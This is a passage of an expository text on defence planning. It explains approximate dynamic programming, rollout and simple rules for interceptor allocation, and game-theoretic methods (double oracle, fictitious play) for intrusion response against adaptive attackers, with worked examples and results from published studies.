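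When the budget is fixed, the model determines only where the money goes, so the risk is poor allocation rather than overspending. If the model assumes that an attacker always finds the best remaining route, closing just one seems pointless. But closing that route could be very useful against criminals who try the same trick on every hospital. A worst-case model may therefore undervalue basic hardening, so the 0.9% that the hospital plan spends on controls is worth re-examining.

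A planner who uses the model to set the budget risks overspending, because the model's damage figures assume that an attack takes place. Brown and colleagues suggest showing policy makers the worst-case damage for each budget. In their example, budgets of 0, 2, 3 and 5 give damage of 10, 9, 6.5 and 3.5. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 saves 3 units of damage if an attack occurs, but only 0.3 on average if the chance of an attack is one in ten. A planner who compares the full 3 units with the price of the extra defences is treating the attack as certain. To set the budget, she needs a forecast of how likely an attack is under each plan, which the worst-case model does not provide.

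## Approximating later stages when there are too many situations

In the models so far, the defender responds to an attack once. But missiles may arrive in waves, and an intruder may stay in a network for weeks, so the defender may have to make a series of decisions. The analyst needs the value of the whole series for each hardening plan being considered, and usually has to estimate it.

### From two missiles to twenty

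Suppose two missiles are heading for a ship. The defender can fire two interceptors now and two more after she sees the result. Each interceptor misses with probability 0.5, and the ship survives only if she destroys both missiles within the two rounds.

Backward induction starts with the second round. If one missile is left, she fires both interceptors at it and succeeds with probability 0.75. If both missiles are left, she has to fire one interceptor at each, and succeeds with probability 0.25. Her chance of saving the ship if she fires one at each missile in the first round is therefore

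$$0.25\times1+0.5\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=0.6875,$$

and if she fires both at the same missile it is

$$0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=0.625.$$

The defender does better by aiming her interceptors at different missiles, because two aimed at the same missile may both hit it, which wastes one.

This calculation involves only three situations, with two, one or no missiles left. If there are twenty missiles and some are harder to hit than others, the defender has to know which ones are left, and there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possibilities. She can spread twenty interceptors over the twenty missiles in about 69 billion ways. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas of $2^n$ situations and $\binom{C+n-1}{n-1}$ allocations for $n$ threats and $C$ interceptors a round.

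A computer that checked a million allocations a second would need 19 hours for a single situation. To check one allocation exactly, it might also have to average over a million combinations of hits and misses. Each step of the Bellman equation thus contains a large optimisation problem, so the analyst has to approximate both the values and the search for the best decision.

### Estimating the value of a situation

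A table of a million values fits easily in a computer's memory, but forty missiles would need a trillion. Instead of a table, the analyst can use a formula with a few adjustable weights. She describes a situation $s$ by *features* $\phi_1(s),\dots,\phi_m(s)$, such as the number of interceptors left or the condition of each city, and estimates its value as

$$\bar V(s)=\sum_{j=1}^m\theta_j\,\phi_j(s).$$

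To find the weights $\theta_j$, she needs a simulator of the attack, a list of features and initial weights. The weights she finds give an estimate for every situation, including those that never came up in the simulation.

Summers (2017), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions*, gives two ways to fit the weights for missile defence. Both estimate the value of a situation just after the defender makes a decision and before any random events occur. This makes the search easier, because the defender can compare decisions by adding each one's expected immediate cost to the estimated value of the situation it leaves. The procedure repeats four steps.

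1. Pick $K$ such situations $s_1,\dots,s_K$ at random and simulate the next salvo in each.
2. Use the current weights to choose the best response to each salvo. Record its expected cost $c_k$ and the situation $s'_k$ that it leaves.
3. Fit new weights $\hat\theta$ to these records by least squares.
4. Replace the current weights $\theta$ by $\alpha\hat\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta$, where $\alpha$ shrinks as the procedure goes on, and return to step 1.

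The two methods differ in step 3. *Least-squares policy evaluation* treats the cost of the salvo plus the estimated value of what follows as an observation of the value of $s_k$, and fits the features to these observations by ordinary regression:

$$v_k=c_k+\gamma\,\theta^{\top}\phi(s'_k),\qquad \hat\theta=(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}v.$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $\Phi$ contains the features of $s_k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the chance that the attack continues after each salvo, so the expected number of salvos is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 5 if $\gamma=0.8$ and 10 if $\gamma=0.9$.

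The other method uses *temporal differences*, which compare an estimate made before a salvo with a better-informed one made after it:

$$d_k=c_k+\gamma\,\theta^{\top}\phi(s'_k)-\theta^{\top}\phi(s_k).$$

Suppose the weights predict a future loss of 10, the next salvo costs 4, and the weights then predict a further loss of 8. With $\gamma=0.9$, the temporal difference is $4+7.2-10=1.2$, which suggests that the first estimate was too low. Summers picks the weights that make the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. If $\Phi'$ contains the features of the situations $s'_k$ and $D=\Phi-\gamma\Phi'$, they are

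$$\hat\theta=(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}c.$$

This formula treats ordinary bad luck as an error in the estimate, so the weights can be biased no matter how many salvos the analyst simulates. A standard correction uses instrumental variables. Summers left it out after early trials suggested it would perform poorly.

Either method can go wrong if the features omit something important. Suppose three missiles are approaching, which an interceptor misses with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the defender has three rounds of three interceptors. If the only feature is the number of missiles left, following the fitted values means destroying as many as she can in each round. She therefore fires two interceptors at the second missile and one at the third, because the second interceptor at the second missile raises the expected number destroyed by 0.16, while one at the hardest missile would add only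 0.10. If she follows the fitted values for two rounds and calculates the last one exactly, she destroys all three missiles about 26% of the time. The best plan, which targets the hardest missile from the first round, succeeds 28.8% of the time.

### Choosing among billions of decisions

Even with a good value function, a defender with twenty interceptors and twenty incoming missiles has 69 billion allocations to compare. She can shorten the search by assigning one interceptor at a time, always to the missile where it adds the most value. This *greedy* search takes 400 comparisons.

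The greedy search finds the best allocation if the total benefit is a sum of separate benefits, one for each missile, and each further interceptor assigned to the same missile adds no more than the one before. The expected number of missiles destroyed in a round meets both conditions. A fitted value function meets the first if it adds up one term per missile, but a neural network generally does not meet it, which is a practical reason to prefer simple formulas.

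A greedy search can fail when the goal is to maximise the chance of destroying *every* missile in a round. That chance is zero until each missile has at least one interceptor assigned to it, so with twenty missiles, the first nineteen interceptors appear to add nothing wherever they go. Chen and colleagues therefore assign one interceptor to each missile first. They then maximise the logarithm of the chance, which turns a product into a sum.

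An analyst can also restrict the decisions in advance. Summers allowed at most two interceptors per target and checked every feasible combination. With fourteen targets, this limit leaves $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, combinations. Such a restriction is harmless only if the excluded decisions are poor. For larger problems, a genetic algorithm can search by combining and altering good decisions, but it may miss the best one, so the analyst cannot easily tell whether a bad result comes from the value function or the search.

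### Fitted policies for missile defence

Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues (2000), in *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, tested fitted value functions on a defender who faces successive waves of ballistic missiles. "Neuro-dynamic programming" is their term for approximate dynamic programming with neural networks trained by simulation. In each wave, the defender decides how many interceptors to fire and how many to keep. The test problems were small enough to solve exactly. Every wave uses up at least one of the attacker's missiles, so a computer can calculate the value of each situation only once, starting from those with the fewest missiles left.

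Later stages can be approximated with a small neural network or with a weighted sum of four features, including the number of interceptors and the number of missiles likely to get through. In a comparison, neither was better in every case, which favours the weighted sum because it is easier to train.

During training, the policies typically improved at first and then oscillated near the optimum, so Bertsekas and colleagues ran more simulations of the most promising ones and kept the best. They also tried a hand-written rule that assigns interceptors one at a time, starting with the missiles aimed at the most valuable assets. In some tests this rule was optimal or very nearly so, and in some others it still beat the trained policies. Training had started from this rule, so it sometimes made the policy worse. One likely reason is that they had tuned the training settings on a single test problem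 very different from those where the rule won.

Davis, Robbins and Lunday (2017), in *Approximate dynamic programming for missile defense interceptor fire control*, measured the error more precisely. They used the temporal-difference method for an attacker who checks the result of each salvo before launching the next. In their most realistic test, the fitted policy was on average 7.74% worse than the optimum. According to Davis's 2016 thesis, *Determination of Fire Control Policies via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, on which the article is based, the fitted policy took a few minutes to compute, compared with 12 hours for the exact method.

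For a planner who wants to compare dozens of stockpiles, the time saved is easily worth an error of this size. But 7.74% is an average over all situations, and the study claims good decisions only for a majority of them. A defender who often faces the remaining situations could do much worse.

Summers, Robbins and Lunday (2020), in *An approximate dynamic programming approach for comparing firing policies*, compared fitted policies with two fixed rules, which fire either one or two interceptors at every incoming missile for as long as supplies last. The second rule is US Army practice. Summers's thesis gives the results in full. A warship can fire at missiles in mid-flight, and a land battery at each of two defended sites can fire at those that get past it. Some missiles split into three if the ship does not stop them. (Summers puts the number of situations at nearly a billion, although the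 formula in the thesis gives about 125 million.)

The thesis covers 32 test cases. For each one, Summers fitted 96 policies by each method and reported the one with the lowest simulated loss. This selection makes the fitted policies look better than they are, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. If all 96 were equally good, then in the shorter conflicts chance alone would make the best look about one point better than it was. Summers also repeated the fitting three times with the chosen settings. The average of those three results is a fairer measure, and the table uses it for least-squares policy evaluation. Each row is a mean over four cases with different values for the two sites.

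| Expected salvos | Attacker's missiles | Interceptors | Fitted policy | One at each | Two at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | less accurate | less accurate | **6.4** | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | less accurate | more accurate | 5.6 | **4.3** | 6.9 |
| 5 | more accurate | less accurate | **8.1** | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| 5 | more accurate | more accurate | 6.8 | **5.9** | 7.7 |
| 10 | less accurate | less accurate | 21.8 | **20.6** | 23.5 |
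| 10 | less accurate | more accurate | 20.6 | **14.6** | 22.0 |
| 10 | more accurate | less accurate | **24.3** | 25.9 | 25.6 |
| 10 | more accurate | more accurate | 22.5 | **18.8** | 23.8 |

Over all 32 cases, the average loss is 14.5 with the fitted policies, 13.6 with one interceptor fired at each missile and 15.7 with two. Summers concludes that the fitted policies do better in short conflicts against accurate missiles, and that firing one interceptor does better in long conflicts against inaccurate ones. The accuracy of the interceptors is a clearer guide to which policy does better. Firing one at each missile has the lowest loss in every case with accurate interceptors, and the fitted policies have the lowest loss only when interceptors are less accurate.

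Summers examined one of the long conflicts that the fitted policies lost, in which the missiles were less accurate and the interceptors more accurate. The defender following these policies kept firing two interceptors at each missile even when the land batteries were running low, so in this case the policies undervalued the remaining interceptors. Summers suggests adding a feature that marks the stock level at which the defender should switch from two to one. Because of the same error, a planner who used these value functions before the attack to decide how many interceptors to buy would probably buy too few.

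### Improving a policy by looking ahead

A fitted value function has to be roughly right everywhere. Rollout needs estimates only for the situations that can follow from the present one. The analyst starts with a *base policy* $\mu$, which can be any rule that is quick to apply, and writes $V^{\mu}(s)$ for the expected loss if the defender follows it from situation $s$ onward. For each decision available now, she simulates what happens if the defender makes that decision and then follows the base policy. The defender takes the decision with the smallest result,

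$$\tilde\mu(s)\in\arg\min_x\Big\{C(s,x)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mu}(S')\mid s,x\big]\Big\},$$

where $C(s,x)$ is the immediate cost of decision $x$ and $S'$ is the situation that follows. After the next round she repeats the calculation from wherever she then is.

Suppose the captain facing two missiles has a poor base policy of always firing both interceptors at the same missile, which saves the ship with probability 0.5625. In the first round, rollout compares this with splitting now and following the base policy afterwards, which succeeds with probability 0.625, so she splits. If both missiles survive, she splits again, because splitting has a 0.25 chance of destroying both in the last round and the base policy has none. The resulting plan is the best available and succeeds with probability 0.6875. Rollout's first-round estimates were too low, but they ranked the two decisions correctly.

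If the analyst calculates $V^{\mu}$ exactly, the rollout policy is never worse than the base policy. If she estimates it by simulation, the guarantee is only approximate. To make the gap between 0.625 and 0.5625 three times its standard error, she would need about 1,100 simulated engagements for each option. She has to run these simulations while the missiles are in the air, and she cannot run them for 69 billion allocations, so in a large problem rollout can only choose among a short list of candidates. Errors in the model of the attack affect every simulation alike, so more runs will not remove them.

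### Grouping similar beliefs

In a network, the defender often doesn't know the situation. She has a belief about it, which she updates by Bayes' rule after each alert. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so *belief aggregation* replaces them with a finite list, which lets her use ordinary dynamic programming.

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, do this in two steps. They first group the network's states by a few features. In one example, a state records which servers an intruder controls, and the features record only which zones of the network contain a compromised server. They then round the defender's belief about the features to the nearest point on a grid where every probability is a multiple of $1/\rho$ for some whole number $\rho$.

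For a single computer with $\rho=4$, the grid has five points, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A belief of 0.77 becomes 0.75, which does little harm, but a belief of 0.09 becomes 0, so the calculation treats a computer with a 9% risk of compromise as certainly safe. A finer grid reduces this error but has more points. Eight servers have 256 possible states, so even $\rho=2$ gives 32,896 grid points.

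The method takes a model of the network, a set of features and a grid, and returns a policy and an approximate value function $\tilde J$. Hammar and colleagues prove that its distance from the true optimal cost $J^*$ satisfies

$$|\tilde J(b)-J^*(b)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\alpha}$$

for every belief $b$. Here $\alpha$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in optimal cost between any two beliefs that the method maps to the same grid point. The approximation is therefore good if it groups only beliefs that are about equally costly. It fails if, say, a zone contains both a payroll server and a printer, and the features do not distinguish which one the intruder has reached.

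The bound shows what makes a good feature, but it is hard to use as a guarantee. With $\alpha=0.95$, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows an error of up to 40. Calculating $\varepsilon$ also requires the optimal cost, which the analyst cannot compute. Hammar and colleagues could check the bound only for a single server, where they found that the actual error was smaller than the bound.

They use the resulting policy as the base policy for rollout. If the defender looks $\ell$ steps ahead before the base policy takes over, the cost $J_{\tilde\mu}$ of the rollout policy satisfies

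$$\|J_{\tilde\mu}-J^*\|\le\frac{2\alpha^{\ell}}{1-\alpha}\,\|\tilde J_\mu-J^*\|,$$

where $\tilde J_\mu$ is the estimated cost of the base policy and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference over all beliefs. With $\alpha=0.95$, the factor in front is 38 for one step and 36 for two, so on paper the second step is hardly worth the effort.

Hammar and colleagues built a test network of eight servers and attacked it with real exploits. They recorded alerts over 24,386 intervals of 30 seconds to estimate how often each kind of attack sets off alerts. In each interval, the defender decides which servers to restart from a clean copy. The base policy had an average cost of 106. A 20-step rollout lowered this to 23.4 with one step of lookahead and to 20.1 with two. Two-step lookahead took 19 seconds per decision, which fits within the 30-second interval.

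A neural network trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method did equally well on average, with a cost of 19.7, though its results varied much more between training runs. Hammar and colleagues then started extra background programs on the servers, which changed the normal pattern of alerts. The cost of the neural network's policy rose to 49.7, while rollout's rose only to 20.9. Retraining the neural network took more than half an hour.

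They also tested the method on CAGE-2, a simulated company network that researchers have used to compare more than 35 methods. The defender can inspect computers, set up decoys, remove malware or reset a machine, which interrupts service. The model has more than $10^{47}$ states, which the features reduce to 427,500. In a second version, the decoys stop working after 20 steps. The table gives average costs over 100 steps.

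| Method | Time per decision | Standard test | Decoys stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy from aggregation | 0.01 s | 15.19 | 61.72 |
| One step of lookahead, no rollout | 0.01 s | 13.32 | 58.23 |
| Two steps of lookahead, 20-step rollout | 14.8 s | 13.23 | 37.89 |
| Cardiff (neural network trained in advance) | 0.01 s | 13.31 | 56.45 |
| C-POMCP (tree search built for CAGE-2) | 30 s | 13.32 | 38.71 |

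The base policy is surprisingly good for such a crude approximation. Its grid has $\rho=1$, so it treats the most likely feature state as certain. In the standard test, a single step of lookahead corrects most of the remaining error, and the long rollout adds nothing measurable. The long rollout helps when the network changes, because it can use a new model at once while the base policy still reflects the old one. But someone has to supply that model, and in a real network the defender would first have to notice that intruders were avoiding her decoys.

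### Simple rules

Fixed rules need no training, and the simplest need very little information. Chen and colleagues study rules for a defender who can fire $C$ interceptors in each round and sees after each round which threats remain. They consider three aims: to destroy all the threats as quickly as possible, to destroy them all by a deadline, and to waste as few interceptors as possible on threats already destroyed.

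*Fair allocation* spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible over the remaining threats. To use it, the defender needs to know which threats are left, but not how hard they are to hit. Chen and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for all three aims if the threats are identical, or if the defender has no more than two interceptors per round. Both conditions hold in the example with two missiles, so the captain could have found the best plan without calculation.

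When threats differ, fair allocation can be suboptimal from the first round. The three missiles with miss probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 are one of Chen and colleagues' counterexamples. With three rounds to go, the only optimal first move is to fire two interceptors at the hardest missile, one at the next and none at the easiest. But a defender who splits her fire evenly in every round, and gives any spare interceptor to the harder missile, does almost as well in this example, destroying all three with probability 0.2881, compared with 0.2883 for the best plan.

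Chen and colleagues also show that the expected time to destroy all threats under fair allocation exceeds the optimum by at most a fixed number of rounds, however many threats there are. This holds if the number of interceptors per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, and no threat is almost certain to be hit or missed. They do not give the fixed number. For a defender with one interceptor per threat in the first round, the expected time grows like the *iterated logarithm* of the number of threats, which is how many times one has to take logarithms before the result is 1 or less. It equals 3 for both twenty threats and a million.

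The guarantee is much weaker if the outcome depends on a single round. When the interceptors divide evenly among $n$ threats, fair allocation achieves at least a fraction $e^{-n/e}$ of the best possible chance of destroying them all. For twenty threats, this fraction is less than a thousandth. The worst cases mix very easy threats with nearly impossible ones. The defender should fire one interceptor at each easy threat and the rest at the hard ones, but fair allocation wastes most of the interceptors on the easy threats.

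If the defender knows how hard each threat is to hit, she can use a greedy rule instead. To avoid wasting interceptors, she assigns each one in turn to the threat most likely to survive those already assigned to it. If $q_i$ is the probability that an interceptor misses threat $i$, and $x_i$ interceptors are already assigned to it, this is the threat with the largest $q_i^{x_i}$. The expected number of useful shots under this rule is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible, and at least 75% with two rounds.

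The other greedy rule maximises the chance of destroying every threat in the current round. It has no such guarantee with two or more rounds, and Chen and colleagues construct cases in which its chance of meeting the deadline is an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible chance. The rule uses extra interceptors on easy threats to try to finish at once, when it should have started on the hard ones.

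The rule has to suit the aim. Suppose a defender has four interceptors and faces two threats, with miss probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. Under the rule for avoiding waste, the defender fires three at the harder threat and one at the easier, and destroys both in that round with probability 0.39. Firing two at each raises that probability to 0.43 and is also the quickest plan on average.

Chen and colleagues compared the rules with the exact optimum for two to seven threats and one to three interceptors per threat. On average, the greedy rule designed for each aim came within 1% of the optimum, and fair allocation within 15%. For larger problems, with up to 30 threats, they could not compute the optimum, so they compared the methods only with each other. A more computationally demanding method, which solves a linear programme in every round, was slightly better than the greedy rule at avoiding waste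 with one interceptor per threat, but worse with more.

### When a heavier method is worth using

Given these results, an analyst who proposes a trained policy for this kind of problem should first show that it beats a greedy rule. Where the greedy rule is within 1% of the optimum, a trained policy can improve on it only slightly, and an error of a few percentage points in the estimated miss probabilities could easily matter more than that improvement.

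But the result does not settle how large a reserve to keep, because the model requires the defender to fire all $C$ interceptors in every round. It also assumes that no new threats arrive and that all threats are equally important. Bertsekas, Davis, Summers and their colleagues were mainly trying to decide how much to hold back, which is harder because an interceptor's future value depends on how long the attack lasts.

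Even there, the simple rule of firing one interceptor at each missile beat Summers's fitted policies in five of the eight groups of cases. But it did badly in short conflicts with less accurate interceptors, so I would not conclude that the defender should always use it. A sensible next experiment would be to use the better fixed rule for each kind of conflict as the base policy for rollout. If the evaluation were accurate, rollout would do at least as well as that rule, a guarantee the fitted policies lacked.

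The case for heavier methods is stronger in networks, where the defender has to act on uncertain beliefs and the system keeps changing. On the eight-server network, rollout cut the cost of the base policy by four-fifths. The only simple rule in that comparison, however, was to restart every server at every fifth step regardless of alerts, at a cost of 168. A fairer competitor would use the alerts. In Hammar and colleagues' cost function, leaving a compromised server running costs $w$ per step and restarting a healthy one costs 1. If the defender believes with probability $b$ that a server is compromised and considers only the present step, she should restart it when $wb>1-b$, that is, when

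$$b>\frac{1}{1+w}.$$

This rule needs only the belief and does no further planning. Without a test of it, it is unclear how much of the improvement required rollout and how much came from using the alerts.

### An attacker who follows a script

All these studies treat the attacker as a fixed random process. In the model of Bertsekas and colleagues, he picks targets with given probabilities. Davis and colleagues let him see the result of each salvo, but he reacts by a fixed rule. In Summers's model, he may keep firing at a site he has already destroyed. Chen and colleagues take the number and difficulty of the threats as given, and Hammar and colleagues name the static attacker as one of the main limitations of their method.

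This assumption is reasonable once the missiles are in the air, since the attacker can no longer change his plan. It is much less reasonable when the defender is choosing a policy that he can observe over months. Suppose she has four interceptors for a single round, and each misses half the time. If one missile arrives, she fires all four at it and it gets through 6% of the time. If the attacker knows that she splits her fire evenly, he can add three cheap decoys that she cannot tell from the real missile. The real missile then gets through half the time. Splitting her fire may still be the best response to four identical threats, but her policy led the attacker to send four instead of one.

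Average accuracy is also less informative when the attacker can influence which situations arise. A policy that is 7.74% worse than the optimum on average may be far worse in a few situations, and the attacker will try to bring those about. The defender can estimate her losses for each of several patterns of attack and prepare for the worst of them, but the attacker may find a pattern she didn't consider. Rollout lets her respond quickly once she has recognised the new pattern and updated her model, but until then she is defending against the old pattern. This is one reason to study methods in which the attacker also learns.

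## Testing the plan against an attacker who adapts to it

A defender who fits her policy to one pattern of attack has no reason to protect what that pattern never targets, so an attacker who studies the policy can strike there. But in most earlier research on automated intrusion response, policies were trained against attackers whose strategy never changed, as Hammar and Stadler (2023) point out in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*.

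In the hidden-attack version of the two-site example, the defender has hardened A once and holds one unit. Every attack produces a signal that points to the correct site 80% of the time. Each policy in the table is exactly optimal against the fixed attacker listed beside it.

| Response policy | Fixed attacker | Loss against him | Loss once he adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the unit to A | attacks only A | 2.00 | 4.80 |
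| Always send the unit to B | attacks only B | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| Always follow the signal | attacks each site half the time | 2.64 | 2.88 |
| Equilibrium (ignore 3 in 13 signals for A) | attacks A 3 times in 13 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

A defender who plans for a more predictable attacker loses more when that attacker changes his behaviour. A defender who always follows the signal expects to lose 2.64, but the attacker can raise that expected loss to 2.88 by always choosing B.

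If the attacker splits his attacks evenly, the defender loses 0.13 more with the equilibrium policy than she would by following every signal, but if he adapts, she loses 0.11 less. Of these two policies, the equilibrium one is better if she thinks the chance that he will adapt is above about 54%.

### The test and its blind spot

The test has four steps.

1. Freeze the defender's policy, including the odds of any random choices.
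2. Solve the attacker's problem against it, which is now an ordinary decision problem for one player.
3. Measure the extra loss, which is her loss against this attack minus the loss she had planned for.
4. If the extra loss is large enough to matter, revise the policy and test it again.

For "always follow the signal", the extra loss is $2.88-2.64=0.24$. That figure also limits what any revision can save. Let $L(\pi,\sigma)$ be the defender's expected loss when she uses policy $\pi$ and the attacker uses strategy $\sigma$, and let $V$ be her loss in equilibrium. If his gains are exactly her losses, then

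$$\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',\sigma)\;\le\;V\;\le\;\max_{\sigma'}L(\pi,\sigma').$$

The left side is the least she can lose to an attacker who sticks to $\sigma$, and the right side is the most she can lose if she sticks to $\pi$. The difference between them is the *exploitability* of the pair, the sum of what the defender and the attacker could each gain by switching to a best response. Here it is 0.24, so the equilibrium loss lies between 2.64 and 2.88. An analyst who considers 0.24 negligible can stop without computing the equilibrium.

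In a large problem, the analyst seldom finds the attacker's best response exactly. The worst attack does at least as much damage as the one the search finds, so the measured extra loss is a lower bound. A search that tried only attacks on A would find a loss of 2.40 for "always follow the signal" and miss the weakness. If the analyst estimates losses by simulation, she also has to re-estimate the loss from the chosen attack with fresh draws, or chance may make that attack look more damaging than it is.

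An imperfect search for the defender's best response causes the opposite error, an estimated loss that is too high. Both errors make the gap between the two sides of the inequality look smaller than it is. A small measured exploitability may therefore mean that the policy is good, or that both searches were poor.

### Double oracle

The *double oracle* method revises the policy by adding the attacks that the test finds, together with the defender's answers to them. (An oracle, in this sense, is any procedure that returns a best response to a given strategy.)

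1. Start with a short list of policies for each side.
2. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which each side can only choose, or randomise, among the policies on its list. This takes one linear programme.
3. Search all possible policies for each side's best response to the other's strategy in that equilibrium.
4. If neither response improves on the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the lists and return to step 2.

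At the two sites, suppose the lists start with "always follow the signal" for the defender and an attack on A for the attacker.

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Loss in the small game | Her best response | His best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | follow | A | 2.40 | always A (2.00) | B (2.88) |
| 2 | follow, always A | A, B | 2.88 | always B (2.40) | B (2.88) |
| 3 | follow, always A, always B | A, B | 2.77 | no improvement | no improvement |

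In the final mixture, the defender follows the signal with probability 10/13 and otherwise sends the unit to B. This is the equilibrium the linear programme gave earlier. She never uses "always A", which entered the list only because in the first round she expected an attack on A.

She has to keep each draw secret. If the attacker always knew which of the two policies she had drawn, he would attack B when she was going to follow the signal and A when she was not. Her average loss would then be 3.14, worse than if she had followed every signal.

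Double oracle resembles column-and-constraint generation, but it adds policies for both the defender and the attacker rather than only adding attacks. If both sides have finitely many policies and the oracles are exact, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium, though in the worst case it lists every policy first.

### Which alerts to investigate

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) uses double oracle to help security staff who receive far more alerts than they can investigate. In each half-hour period, the attacker sees the waiting alerts and launches attacks within a budget. These attacks add real alerts to the false ones, and the defender investigates as many as she has time for. She stops an attack if she investigates any alert it caused. She chooses at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities she uses but not the outcome of the draw.

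The space of policies is too large to search exactly, so both oracles train neural networks by reinforcement learning. The method is therefore no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but in the experiments it settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

In one test, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic that they had scaled up to resemble a larger network. The traffic produced about 92,000 false alerts per period on average, and in one set of runs the defender could investigate 1,000. The learned policy did about 50% better than dividing the effort equally among alert types, which did much better than Suricata's own fixed priorities.

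The fixed priorities fail because two of the seven alert types in the test have top priority and together produce about 48,000 false alerts per period. A defender with time to investigate 1,000 alerts never reaches the other five types, and so misses the four of the seven attacks that cause no top-priority alerts. One of these, an attack on a web application, sets off six alerts of a type with about 1,600 false alerts. Dividing the 1,000 investigations equally among the seven types gives that type 143, which is enough to catch the attack about 43% of the time.

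Tong and colleagues also varied the attacker. When the defender misjudged his budget, her loss was only about 5% higher than if she had known it. The learned policy also beat the simpler rules against two cruder attackers, one who spread his budget evenly and one who went for the most damaging attacks first. These checks are useful, but the main comparison has the weakness described above. The same learning algorithm trained the defender's policy and searched for the attack on it, so both training and testing would have missed an attack that this algorithm is bad at finding.

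### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play* needs no linear programme. Each side responds to the average of what the other has done so far.

1. Start with any policy for each side.
2. Find the defender's best response to the attacker's past policies, with each past round equally likely to recur. Do the same for the attacker.
3. Add both responses to the record. Each side's current strategy is to draw one of its past policies at random.
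4. Stop when the exploitability of the two current strategies is small enough. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Averaging prevents the endless switching between A and B that alternating best responses would cause. Both sides' strategies approach the equilibrium when one side's gain is the other's loss.

The average strategies approach equilibrium slowly and unevenly. Suppose the first round pairs "always follow the signal" with an attack on B. After 10 rounds, the defender's average strategy loses at most 2.78, close to the equilibrium value of 2.77. But 7 of the 10 recorded attacks are on A, so she keeps following every signal while the attacker has returned to B. After 31 rounds, her average strategy can lose 2.85. She then sends the unit to B for the next ten rounds, which is too many, and after 41 rounds her average strategy can lose 2.87 to an attack on A. The next peak, after more than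 90 rounds, is still 2.82. An analyst should therefore stop when the measured exploitability is small, not after a fixed number of rounds.

Hammar and Stadler reduced the computation needed in each round by proving what form the best responses take. In their model, the defender has a fixed series of countermeasures, from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic, and must decide when to take the next one. The intruder decides when to start and when to break off. If high alert counts are relatively more common during intrusions, the defender has a best response that is a *threshold policy*, in which she takes the next measure once her belief that an intrusion is under way passes a certain level. That level rises or stays the same as she uses up her measures. If the chance that the defender is about to act rises with her belief, the intruder's best response also has thresholds,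 set on that chance.

Given this result, finding the defender's best response with seven countermeasures means finding seven numbers, and finding the intruder's means finding 14. Without it, a policy would have to specify an action for every possible belief. However, the intruder in this model adapts only his timing. Once inside, he follows a fixed script, so the resulting policy has not been tested against an intruder who changes his methods.

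A larger network needs a further simplification. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) describes each server by its network zone, whether the attacker has discovered it and whether he has compromised it. With ten zones, one server has 40 possible states and ten servers have about $10^{16}$. Under certain assumptions, the best response for the whole network consists of best responses for the individual servers, so a computer can solve ten small problems in parallel. The algorithm combines this decomposition with fictitious play. It came close to an equilibrium and clearly outperformed an established method on a realistic network. A later version of the paper (Hammar and Stadler, 2025) reports the same result and calls the method Decompositional Fictitious Play.

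The decomposition assumes that what happens on one server does not change the attacker's chances on another. In the model, a foothold on a mail server therefore cannot make the neighbouring database easier to reach, although many real intrusions spread this way. An analyst who uses the decomposition should run the adaptive-attacker test on a model that restores the dependence between servers.

### Revising the opponent as well as the plan

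Both methods require the analyst to know how the network works and to prepare a policy in advance. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) let the defender revise her beliefs about the network and the attacker during the contest. They cite the 2017 NotPetya malware, which was designed for destruction. Many organisations at first treated it as ransomware, and this mistake delayed effective responses.

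The defender starts with two lists of *conjectures*, one of possible models of the network and one of how many steps ahead the attacker might plan. The list of models may not include the true one. At each step she does the following.

1. Read the new alerts and update the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule.
2. Draw one model and one planning depth according to these probabilities, and treat them as true.
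3. Predict the attacker's strategy by rollout, on the assumption that he improves on a known base strategy by looking that many steps ahead.
4. Choose her own action by rollout against this prediction.

Hammar and colleagues prove the two usual guarantees for rollout, each with a condition. The policy is never worse than the base policy if one evaluates both under the conjectured model, and the bound on its distance from the optimum holds if the conjecture correctly predicts the game over the steps the defender looks ahead. They also prove that her beliefs about the network converge on the candidates that best fit the alerts, provided the network stops changing. In one simulation, every attempted compromise succeeded but her candidates for the success rate went no higher than 80%, so the best-fitting candidates, towards which her belief moved, were still wrong.

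These results do not guarantee how well the defender does in the worst case. The optimum in the second result is the best response to the predicted attacker, and a best response to a prediction can be very exploitable, as "always send the unit to B" was in the two-site example. The method also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's base strategy and is uncertain only about how far ahead he plans.

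In the experiments, the defender's cost swung up and down without settling when both sides used reinforcement learning to answer each other's latest strategy. It stayed much steadier under the conjectural method. That method converged in about 7 minutes with two candidate planning depths, and in more than three hours with four depths and 192 network models. Fictitious play took about 80 hours to nearly converge. Hammar and colleagues warn that these times are not directly comparable, because the methods are designed to find different kinds of equilibrium.

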